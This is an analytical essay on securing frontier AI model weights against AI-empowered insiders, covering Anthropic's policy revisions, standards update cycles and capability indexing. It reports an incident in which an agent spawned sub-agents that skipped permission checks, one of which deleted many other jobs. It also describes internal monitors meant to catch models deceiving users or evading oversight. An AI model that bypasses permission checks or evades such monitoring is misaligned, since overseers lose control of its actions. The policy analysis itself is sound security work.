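| Much access | The insider in OC3 | Until recently, a few security and infrastructure engineers, and spies placed by a state |

AI moves people from the left column to the right by making them more skilled. In the top row, it turns amateurs into competent hackers, and a company at SL3 already has protections against those. In the bottom row, it creates skilled insiders, who used to be rare. RAND's experts thought that only states (OC4 and OC5) had much chance of getting a spy hired, so attackers with both access and skill would mostly have worked for states. A disgruntled employee with a good AI agent might now have both.

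That employee is still much weaker than an OC4 operation. The company knows who they are, they probably live within reach of the police, and they have a career to lose. AI changes none of this, so deterrence still works better on insiders than on a gang abroad.

### What AI adds to an employee's access

AI can explain systems that an employee has never worked on. Nobody at a large developer understands all of its infrastructure, and an employee who wanted to learn about an unfamiliar part once had to ask colleagues, who might have wondered why. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal coding assistants and research tools may also reveal information to staff who lack permission to see it. This can happen without malice if the assistant can read more of the company's code than its user can.

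*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) provides some evidence of how well models understand a developer's internal systems. It describes a test of whether Anthropic's models can find the root causes of problems that its staff had already solved. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Mythos 5 diagnosed 50.3% of the rest, and an unreleased model, Model 2, diagnosed 62.8%. Diagnosing a fault is very different from stealing weights, but both require working out how an unfamiliar system behaves.

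AI can also write the software an employee needs for an attack. Most of the attackers that Guru and colleagues studied used it this way. An outsider with good tools still has to reach the right network, while an insider may already have access to it, so help with tools could make more difference to an insider.

Finally, staff may have access to better models than the public. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), but its employees can use it. Internal models may also have fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found that the outside attackers the company caught had all used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models rather than the more capable Fable or Mythos. Evidence about outsiders may therefore understate what an insider could do.

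All of this is inferred, because the evidence from hacking trials and banned accounts mostly concerns outsiders. The employer can also record what employees ask for when they use the company's own models, an advantage it lacks against a gang.

### How "sophisticated" insiders left the standard

In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 security that included measures against insider threats. The company intended to remove standing access to model weights. Employees who needed access would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and confirm the request with a hardware device, and their access would expire. The plans also included an insider-threat programme and fake model weights as bait for intruders.

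On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the ASL-3 standard, which had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". This narrowed the standard shortly before Anthropic had to meet it, when it activated ASL-3 protections later that month.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it refers to access rather than skill. A footnote in version 2.2 defines a sophisticated insider as one who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A basic insider meets neither condition. For weights, this definition excludes the whole bottom row of the two-by-two table, including RAND's example of a senior researcher, if that researcher can request access.

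Despite their similar names, ASL-3 and SL3 therefore differ in which insiders they cover. SL3 is meant to stop both the outside attackers and the insiders in OC3, while ASL-3 under version 2.2 covers the outside attackers and only the insiders with the least access to the weights.

### Who counts as an insider

The exclusion led to a public dispute about people who don't work for Anthropic. Copies of Claude run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A critic pointed out that version 2.2 promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and that such a team at one of these companies would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines if an executive backed it. On that reading, Anthropic was not meeting its own standard.

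An Anthropic employee replied that this threat was out of scope because anyone with authorised access is an insider, whoever employs them. The employee argued that all such people are hard to guard against in the same ways, and that the company has its own reasons to vet them and keep their number small. The main worry at this level of capability was individual terrorists and small groups, and theft by a cloud provider would add little to that risk.

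The critic's reading fits the text better. Version 2.2 lists "internal employees" among the groups it covers, deals with suppliers separately, and requires models to meet the standard even in a partner's environment. The critic had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people and estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 under the employee's reading.

Separately, the participants disagreed about how likely such a theft was. The critic estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. Another participant thought the chance was close to zero because the executives would be risking prison. Even the lower estimate wouldn't settle whether Anthropic met the standard, which promised protection against a class of attacker, with no exception for those who had little motive.

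The Anthropic employee agreed to push for clearer wording and concluded that the policy had probably been too detailed. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, refers to employees, contractors and "other insiders" without defining them, so it is still unclear whether a cloud provider's technicians count as insiders.

### When AI supplies the sophistication

If "sophisticated" had its ordinary meaning, the standard would exclude more employees as AI improved. An employee who gained an expert's abilities from an AI agent would count as sophisticated and be excluded, even though they had become more dangerous.

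AI doesn't change which employees fall under the footnote's definition, because an employee's permissions are the same with or without an agent. But it does undermine the justification. Anthropic gave two reasons that concern weapons. The first is that a catastrophe would involve many people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats a model's refusals) is more likely than a theft to lead to that. The second is that "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not significantly affect the risk.

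The second reason depends on a number that AI can change. Suppose that 1,000 people can get access to the weights, that 2% of them have the skill to steal a copy, and that each has a 0.1% chance per year of being willing to try. (All three figures are invented.) If willingness is independent of skill, the chance that at least one skilled person is willing in a given year is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%.

If AI raises the skilled share to 50%, there are 500 such people instead of 20, and the chance becomes

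1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

The employees in this example are no less loyal than before, but the company can no longer assume that few of them have the skills to carry out the theft. Approvals and monitoring might still stop it.

The first reason is stronger, since thousands of people can use one jailbreak posted online. But a thief can post stolen weights too, and another route to an unguarded model later came to light. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, says there were roughly 50,000 contractors and that only the firms supplying them had vetted them. The fault also turned off the record of what the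 filters would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

The same commentary describes a more deliberate case from April 2026. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors did not get any model weights or customer data.

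Most people would probably not consider these contractors sophisticated insiders. Their cases suggest that an insider clause should include suppliers' staff and cover the use of restricted models as well as the theft of weights.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for models that can automate AI research, which was that the danger came from sabotage by the AI itself and generally didn't depend on theft. That reason doesn't cover a thief who wants to run the automated researcher on their own computers, and an insider is well placed to supply the model.

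### Rules that reach the chief executive

Version 3.4 is much stricter, but only at a higher threshold, reached when AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI-driven research has doubled the pace of progress. A developer at that point should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use its AI to do significantly more catastrophic harm. The argument must cover internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products, and staff who might alter a model without permission. Making this argument will probably require controls on every employee and contractor, "up to and including the company’s CEO".

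This is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company also judged that its models had not reached the threshold. Until they do, the older exclusion applies, and the report still treats sophisticated insiders as out of scope.

A similar gap exists for models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, which includes all the insider protections of SL3. But for its own models of this kind, it plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3, which does not cover the insiders with the most access.

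Anthropic has a plan called "eyes on everything" for the higher threshold. It intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders. thezvi thinks the company is some way from completing its plans for this threshold.

The August report describes the monitoring that existed in July. AI models reviewed records of internal AI use after the fact and passed the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week. The models reviewed all of some common kinds of agent use, but well under 1% of some other traffic. Anthropic acknowledges further weaknesses, some of which it describes only in the unredacted version.

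Anthropic built these monitors mainly to catch a model acting against its user. They look for a model that deceives the user, sabotages the assigned task or tries to avoid oversight. They may miss a malicious employee, because the model may be doing exactly what that employee asked. The monitors also look for actions that weaken the company's security, which should catch some of these cases, but a company worried about its staff needs to test specifically for misuse by employees.

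One incident in the report shows why complete logs matter. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the deletions. It believes the agent that deleted the jobs was trying to delete only its own, but has no record to confirm this. Nobody suspects the employee of malice, but a malicious employee in the same position might have gone unnoticed by doing something less noticeable than deleting jobs.

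On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had extended monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. The company had also cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and was still building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker protections. Such controls are useful, but it is harder to stop an employee who wants to remove them.

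### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Insiders can steal algorithmic insights as well as weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied these insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better, and the experts at their workshop consistently named human sources as the top threat. These sources include spies, bribed staff, and employees who say too much at a conference or a party. Only three of the 20 experts specialised in attacks through people, so the finding doesn't simply reflect specialists promoting their own subject.

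AI makes little difference to this kind of leak. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to explain in a phone call, and an employee who knows one needs no technical skill to pass it on. The best-known criminal case also involved knowledge rather than weights. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding copied the files in 2022 and 2023, before AI agents could have helped much.

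An insider with access to algorithmic secrets has always had nearly everything needed to steal them. AI is making this more true of weights, by supplying the skill that stealing them used to require. But a terabyte of numbers is too much to memorize or pass on in conversation, so the weights still have to leave through some physical or digital exit. The company can guard that exit without knowing which employee to distrust.

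### Limiting access or watching people

A company can respond to more capable insiders by restricting what any one person can do or by watching people more closely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend both to protect algorithmic insights, and the staff measures they list become severe at the higher security levels.

| Level | Measures for staff |
|---|---|
| 2 | Security training, formal exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
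| 3 | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that looks for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Reporting of relationships, strict rules on foreign travel, review of publications, compulsory holidays, remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | Security clearance or its equivalent, no remote work on protected ideas, travel restrictions, living quarters on site |

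The experts mostly agreed that there was a security need for the stricter measures and that the drawbacks were serious, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. At level 4, a researcher would have to tell the company about relationships and submit publications for review, and some of the best people would presumably go elsewhere.

Monitoring staff also produces many false alarms, because malicious employees are rare. In another invented example, a company has 5,000 staff, one of whom is planning a theft, and its monitoring flags a thief 90% of the time and an innocent person 1% of the time. It will flag about 50 innocent people and probably the thief, so about 98% of the people flagged will be innocent.

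A stricter filter reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. According to thezvi, the second stage of Anthropic's monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two categories it also discards most of the real cases. That monitoring looks for misbehaving models, so a false alarm wastes some of a researcher's time, but a false alarm about a colleague can damage that person's career.

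Surveillance can also discourage staff from reporting breaches of Anthropic's policy, which the policy depends on. Version 3.4 lets staff report breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. But an employee gathering evidence for a report may look much like one gathering secrets, and anonymity is hard to believe in when everything is logged. Compartments also leave fewer people able to notice if the public version of a Risk Report leaves out something important. Anthropic used to share the unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but version 3.4 requires it to share them with only 200, partly because the company is growing and some of the information is very sensitive.

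The rules can bind the chief executive only if someone who doesn't answer to the chief executive controls the access logs. Version 3.4 already sends complaints about the officer in charge of the policy to at least one board member, and a company could similarly give the board control over the logs of its executives' access.

Limits on access seem the better place to start for a requirement at SL3. Fewer standing accounts, a second person's approval and a narrow interface to the weights apply to everyone equally, and they work even if the company does not know who is disloyal. Full logging of internal AI use and of every system that holds weights is also justified, since it covers work with dangerous assets and not employees' private lives. AI gives much less reason to bring forward the rules on relationships and travel, which mainly defend against recruitment by a foreign state.

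The model clause for OC3 also needs two changes. It assumes an insider has the best AI tools that someone with $10,000 could "buy, download or steal", which omits the ones an employer provides. The clause should add any model the insider can use through their work, including unreleased models and versions with fewer restrictions. It should also expand "employee or contractor" to include the staff of cloud providers and other suppliers who can reach the weights or the restricted models.

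## Comparing the revision cycles of standards with the pace of attacker growth

The model clause for OC3 has already needed three amendments, one on stolen computing and two on insiders. A company could make such changes to its own policy within weeks. In a published standard, the same changes could take years to take effect, because experts have to agree on the text, organisations have to adopt it, and assessors have to check compliance.

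### How long standards take to change

The table compares two successive versions of six widely used standards.

| Standard | Subject | Versions compared | Gap | Time for adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Security measures for US federal systems | April 2013, September 2020 | 7 years 5 months | One year for agencies' existing systems |
| NIST SP 800-171 | Sensitive government data held by contractors | February 2020, May 2024 | 4 years 3 months | The Pentagon still required the 2020 version in late 2025 |
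| FIPS 140 | Cryptographic products for the US government | May 2001, March 2019 | 17 years 10 months | NIST's schedule kept old certificates active until September 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Management of information security | October 2013, October 2022 | 9 years | Three years |
| IEC 62443, part 2-1 | Security programmes for industrial plants | 2010, 2024 | About 14 years | No common deadline; contracts and regulators decide |
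| Common Criteria | Security of IT products | September 2006, November 2022 | 16 years 2 months | Most new evaluations could use the old version until June 2024 |

The gaps overstate the delay somewhat, because standards bodies also issue smaller updates. The Common Criteria had four minor revisions between the two versions in the table. NIST added measures on software updates to SP 800-53 in August 2025, less than three months after the executive order requesting them, so it can move quickly when a change is narrow and has a deadline.

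Full revisions take longer to write. NIST published the first draft of the current SP 800-53 in August 2017 and the final text three years later. SP 800-171 took only a year from first draft to final text. FIPS 140-3 took almost twelve years, from a draft in 2007 to approval in 2019, even though its predecessor provided for a review every five years. AI developers' frameworks mostly provide for a yearly review, which does not commit the developers to changing the text.

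Adoption adds a separate delay, often outside the control of the body that wrote the standard. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for American federal agencies, published its requirements based on the new SP 800-53 in May 2023, 32 months after NIST finished the text. Days before NIST published the 2024 version of SP 800-171, the Pentagon told its contractors to keep following the 2020 version. The Pentagon was still using the 2020 version when it began writing certification into contracts in November 2025.

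Certification can then hinder the security it is supposed to guarantee. A FIPS 140 certificate applies to one version of a product, so a vendor that fixes a flaw may have to sell an uncertified product until the new version is certified. NIST has a faster process for such fixes, but the vendor still has to go through it.

A standard can be old without relying on an outdated view of attackers. ISO/IEC 27001 requires each organisation to assess its own risks at planned intervals and contains no estimate of what attackers can do, so a company can use the 2022 text to prepare for this year's attackers. RAND's benchmarks are more likely to fall behind because they depend on its attacker classes, which RAND reused unchanged in July 2026, 26 months after publishing them.

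### Anthropic's monthly revisions

Anthropic's policy has changed much faster than any of these standards. Anthropic lists nine versions in its changelog.

| Version | In force from | Main change | Attackers that weight security must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | Defined for the first time |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexible thresholds and safeguards | Clarified, with lists of who is in and out of scope |
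| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New capability thresholds | No change listed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Exclusion of more insiders | Narrowed |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite | Rewritten |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research | No change listed |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the company's oversight trust | No change listed |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | No change listed |
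| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised research threshold; rules on sharing and redacting reports | No change listed |

The five versions of 2026 came out within 134 days, about one every 34 days after the first. Only the rewrite changed the adversary definition. The other four dealt with how dangerous a model has to be before stricter rules apply, and with who reviews the company's reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report, and none of that section's headings concerns attackers.

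Yet attackers' tools improved a great deal in those months. Anthropic could have amended its definition at any of four points, so it needed a reason to consider attackers when revising it, not a faster revision cycle.

The rewrite made part of the definition less likely to go out of date. Anthropic now considers lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which kinds of actor the argument must address. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. That wording doesn't need to be amended to cover stronger attackers as they appear.

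In its own plan for models that could help novices make weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its measures at least as robust as the ASL-3 protections. It also expects to keep theft from making small groups significantly more dangerous, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt. The firm promise is relative only to Anthropic's earlier measures, so the company could keep it in full even if attackers became able to defeat both the old measures and the new ones.

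### What a delay costs

Suppose that attackers' capability doubles every d months, and that T months pass between the day drafters settle their assumptions about attackers and the day organisations must comply. By then, capability has grown by a factor of

2^(T/d).

| Doubling time (d) | T = 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 1.2 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 34 | 200 | 7,000 |
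| 8 months | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 | 23 | 180 |
| 12 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 24 months | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 5.7 |

The first two rows use the AI Security Institute's February 2026 and November 2025 estimates for the length of hacking tasks. The other two allow for slower growth. ISO/IEC 27001's three-year transition corresponds to the 36-month column, without counting drafting time.

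The table gives the gap on the first day of a new rule, when it is smallest. If new rules take effect every R months, the assumptions behind the current rule are T months old at the start of each cycle and T + R months old at the end. With a doubling time of eight months, a delay (T) of twelve months and a new rule every two years (R = 24), attackers are 2.8 times as capable as the drafters assumed when the rule takes effect and about 23 times as capable just before it is replaced. A new rule every year would reduce the second figure to 8 but leave the first at 2.8, which only faster drafting and adoption can reduce.

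Drafters could instead write for the attackers they expect when the rule applies, but a three-year forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of nine. Over three years, a doubling time of eight months gives growth of 23 times, and one of 4.7 months gives 200 times. The Institute moved from the first estimate to the second in about three months.

These factors describe the length of task that AI can complete, and doubling that length doesn't necessarily double the harm. Suppose a theft includes one step that would take an expert 40 hours, and that agents can reliably do five hours' work. After two doublings they can do 20 hours' work, which may still be too little for the theft. The third doubling takes them to 40 hours and makes the theft feasible, so most of the increase in danger comes then. In practice, the change would be less abrupt, because success tends to fall off gradually as tasks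 get longer. If the thief also needs an insider's access and can't get it, even the third doubling makes little difference.

Defenders also use better models, which reduces the net effect. Criminals may get new tools some months after the leading companies do, but a constant delay lowers their capability at every date without changing how fast it grows. The table can therefore help a standards body judge when to review the assumptions behind a rule, but not how much stronger the protections should be. A body that expects two or three doublings before its rule takes effect should at least check whether any of them would let attackers complete a step that now stops them.

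### The design basis threat

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, keeps the stable part of its adversary definition separate from the part it may need to change quickly. Its design basis threat describes the attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to defeat. The public rule names no organisation, but describes attackers who are well trained, including in military skills, willing to kill or be killed, and able to identify the equipment they need to destroy. They may come in one group or several, through more than one entrance, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from somebody inside. The rule also covers insiders, bombs in vehicles or boats, and cyberattacks.

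The public text omits the number of attackers, the specific weapons and the size of the bombs. These details are in restricted documents on "adversary characteristics", available to the people who plan a plant's defence. When the NRC adopted the present form of the rule in 2007, it said it could revise those documents without amending the rule, provided the changes stayed within the rule's wording. NRC staff review the threat every year, using information from intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

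The NRC also used orders to act before it finished a new rule. After the attacks of September 2001, it ordered interim security measures in February 2002 and a stronger design basis threat in April 2003. Plants had until October 2004 to comply, just over three years after the attacks. In 2005, Congress told the NRC to put a revised threat into its regulations, and the NRC issued the final rule in March 2007. Without the orders, the stronger requirement could have taken effect two and a half years later or more.

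Some protections still took years to put in place, even with the details separated from the rule. The 2007 rule added the words "a cyber attack", and the NRC set out what plants had to do about it in a second rule in 2009. Plants put a first set of protections in place by the end of 2012, and many completed their full programmes only around 2017. A regulator can revise its description of the attacker quickly, but the engineering that plants must then do can take years.

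A 1967 rule limits the whole scheme by exempting operators from protecting reactors against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The rule arose from a dispute over a Florida reactor whose opponents pointed out how close it was to Cuba. The government answered that national defence was its job, not a power company's. The NRC reasoned similarly in 2007 when it left deliberate airliner crashes out of the design basis threat, relying on airport security and the military to prevent them.

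That division of labour makes sense for a reactor in Florida, since the air force can intercept an aircraft on its way there. It works poorly for model weights because no agency routinely defends an AI company's network against foreign intelligence services. If a requirement excludes state attackers, somebody has to specify who else will stop them.

AI would also worsen a problem with the exclusion. In practice, the NRC asks which threats a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat, so the rule stops covering attackers who become too strong for the guards. If an AI standard used the same test, criminals with capable AI agents might fall out of scope as they became more dangerous. The model clause avoids this by excluding only operations that depend on state powers, regardless of the attackers' skill.

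*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, draws lessons for AI from interviews and case studies of seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including those for nuclear security, chemical plants and health care. For the strictest of its proposed systems, the study recommends a mixture of prescribed measures, required outcomes and requirements based on risk, with explicit goals for protection against states. This mixture suits a document divided into parts that are revised at different rates, because a required outcome, such as stopping a described attacker, can stay the same for years while the prescribed measures change as old ones stop achieving it.

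Other schemes already divide their rules in this way. In November 2021, the American cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix every flaw on its list of those that attackers were known to be exploiting. CISA could then add a flaw to the list as soon as it had evidence of attacks, without revising the order. The deadline for fixing new flaws was normally two weeks.

Anthropic also keeps goals for its safety work in a separate roadmap, which it can change without issuing a new policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks better than all the participants in the company's bug bounty combined. Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. The roadmap is a weaker instrument than the NRC's restricted documents, which plants must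 follow, because its public goals are not binding.

### Reasons to revise slowly

Auditors need a fixed text, because a company can't demonstrate that it met a requirement last year if the requirement changed every month and nobody can establish which version applied. Common versions also let a customer compare two suppliers. These are reasons to prefer numbered, dated editions to continuously edited documents, but they don't require nine years between editions.

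Investment is a better reason to revise standards slowly. A company that spends two years rebuilding a data centre to meet a standard needs some confidence that the result will still comply. The US Department of Energy, which guards material for nuclear weapons under its own design basis threat, issued a new version in May 2003 and replaced it in October 2004. The replacement may well have been right, since attackers had not become less dangerous in between, but sites had to revise plans they were still carrying out to meet the 2003 version. Companies that expect such changes may wait for the next version instead of building.

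Slow revision can also make it harder for an organisation to weaken a standard it has to meet. Anthropic described version 2.2, which excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 standard, as a "minor revision". The company published the change and its reasons, but outsiders had no chance to object first. Under its current policy, the board must approve a change and the company must publish it on or before the day it takes effect, so the company can announce a weaker rule and start following it on the same day.

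A larger change followed in the 2026 rewrite. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It now commits to such delays mainly in cases that depend on its competitors, for example when it has a clear lead. Anthropic explained this change openly too. Its argument that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in the lead deserves an answer, but readers who relied on the old commitment had to accept the new one immediately.

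Slow procedures alone don't prevent requirements from being weakened. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had prepared its 2003 design basis threat. NRC staff had dropped some weapons from their draft and reduced others after the nuclear industry objected. The auditors concluded that the process gave the appearance of basing the threat on what industry considered reasonable to defend against. The NRC took years over its rule, and the disputed details were in the restricted part, which the public could not see.

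A divided document therefore needs different rules for strengthening and weakening requirements. The maintainer should be able to add a stronger attacker to the annex at short notice, since a mistaken addition mainly costs money and the maintainer can withdraw it. Removing an attacker or lowering a figure should take longer and require a published reason, because a theft that happens before the maintainer corrects a mistake cannot be undone.

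One objection to making requirements slow to remove is that they would pile up. In 2017, NIST advised against making staff change their passwords regularly, partly because the practice pushed people towards weaker passwords, but many security rules continued to require it. Slow removal would have kept that requirement in place even longer. This objection applies mostly to prescribed measures, which can turn out to be useless or harmful, and less to the description of the attackers a system must stop. A maintainer could therefore retire measures quickly as long as the system still stops every attacker in that description.

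### The accord of September 2026

Six AI companies now have to write their own standards within a few weeks. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the voluntary agreement that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the message to the companies as an invitation to press ahead and police themselves. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the government's AI task force formally adopted its charter in October.

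The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the White House published deadlines that the task force and the companies had agreed (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and should aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. As of 6 December, none of these deadlines had arrived, the pledges remained voluntary, and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

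Mitch and colleagues identify four things that make a compliance system work: a lead body with enough authority and expertise, security requirements, compliance checks, and enforcement. They find that systems weak in any of these had less compliance and more frequent security gaps. The accord has a task force and will have auditors. But each company writes its own requirements, and a voluntary pledge has little enforcement beyond embarrassment and political pressure.

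This places the accord somewhere between the study's two weakest options. Self-regulation with government help rates low for both security and likely compliance, although it burdens companies least. Industry-led certification rates medium-low on both, but it would involve common standards, a public register of certified companies and the power to remove companies from that register. The accord's published deadlines include none of these.

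One advantage of the short timetable is that companies writing their standards in December and January can use current evidence about attackers, so the gap should be small on the first day. It will grow after that, because none of the dated commitments requires a company to revise its standards. If a company did not update its attacker assumptions until January 2029, the 24-month column of the table would apply, with growth of 2 to 34 times.

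"Technical safety controls" may not include protection of the weights, so a company should first state that they do. It could then divide its standard into two parts. The stable part would require the company to stop the attackers described in an annex and give the board committee control over changes. It would also require the auditor to use the edition in force on the date of each audit. The annex would contain the attacker profiles from the model clause, along with a date and a list of the AI tools those attackers can obtain.

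A reasonable schedule might be a new annex every six months, with three months to comply. If each annex used current evidence, the assumptions in force would never be more than nine months old. Over nine months, capability grows 2.2 times if it doubles every eight months and 3.8 times if it doubles every 4.7 months. Additions could take effect sooner in an emergency, while removals would need a published comment from the auditor and perhaps 90 days' notice. Measures that require new hardware or buildings can't be completed in three months, so the annex would have to set later deadlines for them and specify how to protect the weights until then.

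## Tying required protections to measured attacker capability

With a new annex every six months, somebody still has to decide each time how much stronger the protections must be. Indexing settles part of that decision in advance by tying the required level of protection to a measured quantity, so the requirement changes when the measurement does. Cryptographers worked out how to do this for encryption keys 25 years ago.

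### Key lengths that grow with attackers' computers

An encryption key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to try if they have no better method. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), Lenstra and Verheul complained that the basis for existing advice on key length was often unclear, and offered a formula instead.

They started from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher from 1977 with 56-bit keys. Finding one DES key takes about 500,000 Mips Years, where a Mips Year is what a VAX 11/780, an early minicomputer, can compute in a year. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that this was enough to protect commercial data until 1982. They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The amount of computing that is as far out of reach in year y as DES was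 in 1982 is therefore

500,000 × 2^((y − 1982)/1.5) × 2^((y − 1982)/10) Mips Years.

Each doubling calls for one more bit, so the key needs at least

56 + (y − 1982) × (1/1.5 + 1/10) bits.

For 2026, that is 56 + 44 × 0.767, or 90 bits after rounding up. RSA, a different kind of encryption, needs 2,236 bits that year because attackers have much faster methods than trying every key. Lenstra and Verheul also expected those methods to become twice as effective every 18 months.

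Anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and keep the rest. For example, a company that was willing to trust DES until 1995 replaces 1982 with 1995 in the formula and needs only 80 bits in 2026. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry and Bulens, 2020) provides a later, simpler version of the method as an online calculator.

Lenstra and Verheul did not assume that the best published attack was the limit of what attackers could do. In 1993, Mike Wiener published a design for a $1 million machine that could find a DES key in 3.5 hours. Lenstra and Verheul tell a story that after he presented it at a conference, somebody offered him a similar machine, already five years old, for 85% of the price.

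### NIST's dated tables

NIST turned the same idea into a schedule. The 2020 edition of its *Recommendation for Key Management* rates each algorithm by its security strength, a measure of the work needed to break it. At a strength of X bits, an attacker needs on average 2^(X − 1) trials. The schedule lists how long each strength remains acceptable. The row for 80 bits comes from an older edition of the table, which *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012) reproduces.

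| Security strength | RSA key of that strength | Status for protecting new data |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 1,024 bits | Acceptable through 2010, deprecated from 2011 to 2013, disallowed from 2014 |
| 112 bits | 2,048 bits | Acceptable through 2030, disallowed from 2031 |
| 128 bits | 3,072 bits | Acceptable, with no end date |

"Deprecated" means an organisation may still use the algorithm if it accepts the risk. The dates gave agencies years of warning, and NIST told them to buy systems that would either stay secure for their whole lifetime or be easy to update.

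NIST has since relaxed the 2031 date. Its later plan, reproduced by NAESB, a standards body for the North American energy industry, deprecates 112-bit digital signatures after 2030 and disallows them only after 2035. NIST made the change because organisations would be busy in those years replacing the same signatures with ones that resist quantum computers, not because attackers had become weaker.

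NIST also proposes to keep the dates in a separate publication on transitions between algorithms. A December 2025 draft of the next edition removes the dates and refers readers to that publication (Barker and Barker, 2025). NIST has also drafted a revision of the separate publication, which covers the move from 112 to 128 bits. The nuclear regulator separated its stable rule from its changeable details in the same way.

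### Why weights are harder to index

Key length was easy to tie to attacker capability because the attack depended mainly on computing power, which people had measured for decades. Stealing model weights also depends on skill, access, money and luck. The closest single measure is the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete, and the AI Security Institute's trend for it goes back only to late 2024.

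Longer keys also add little burden. By Lenstra and Verheul's formula, a 128-bit key of the DES type would last until the mid-2070s, which gives a company fifty years of margin. They calculated that RSA keys meant to last until 2040 would be 9 to 27 times slower to use than the keys of 2001, but even that seemed manageable because processors would also get faster. A company can't move to SL4 in small steps like this, because it would have to rebuild its servers around confidential computing, which can't be done partway.

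Security requirements for weights are in one respect easier to set than key lengths, because a developer that still has the only copies of its weights can add protections later. An eavesdropper can record an encrypted message today and break it in twenty years, so the key has to be long enough from the start. An index for weights therefore has to cover expected attacker capability only for the time needed to put the next protection in place.

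Lenstra and Verheul warn that, in their experience, nearly all failures came from badly designed protocols or poor passwords, and hardly any from short keys. Any index can likewise leave out important risks. One based on hacking ability could work perfectly and still not account for a thief who bribes an engineer.

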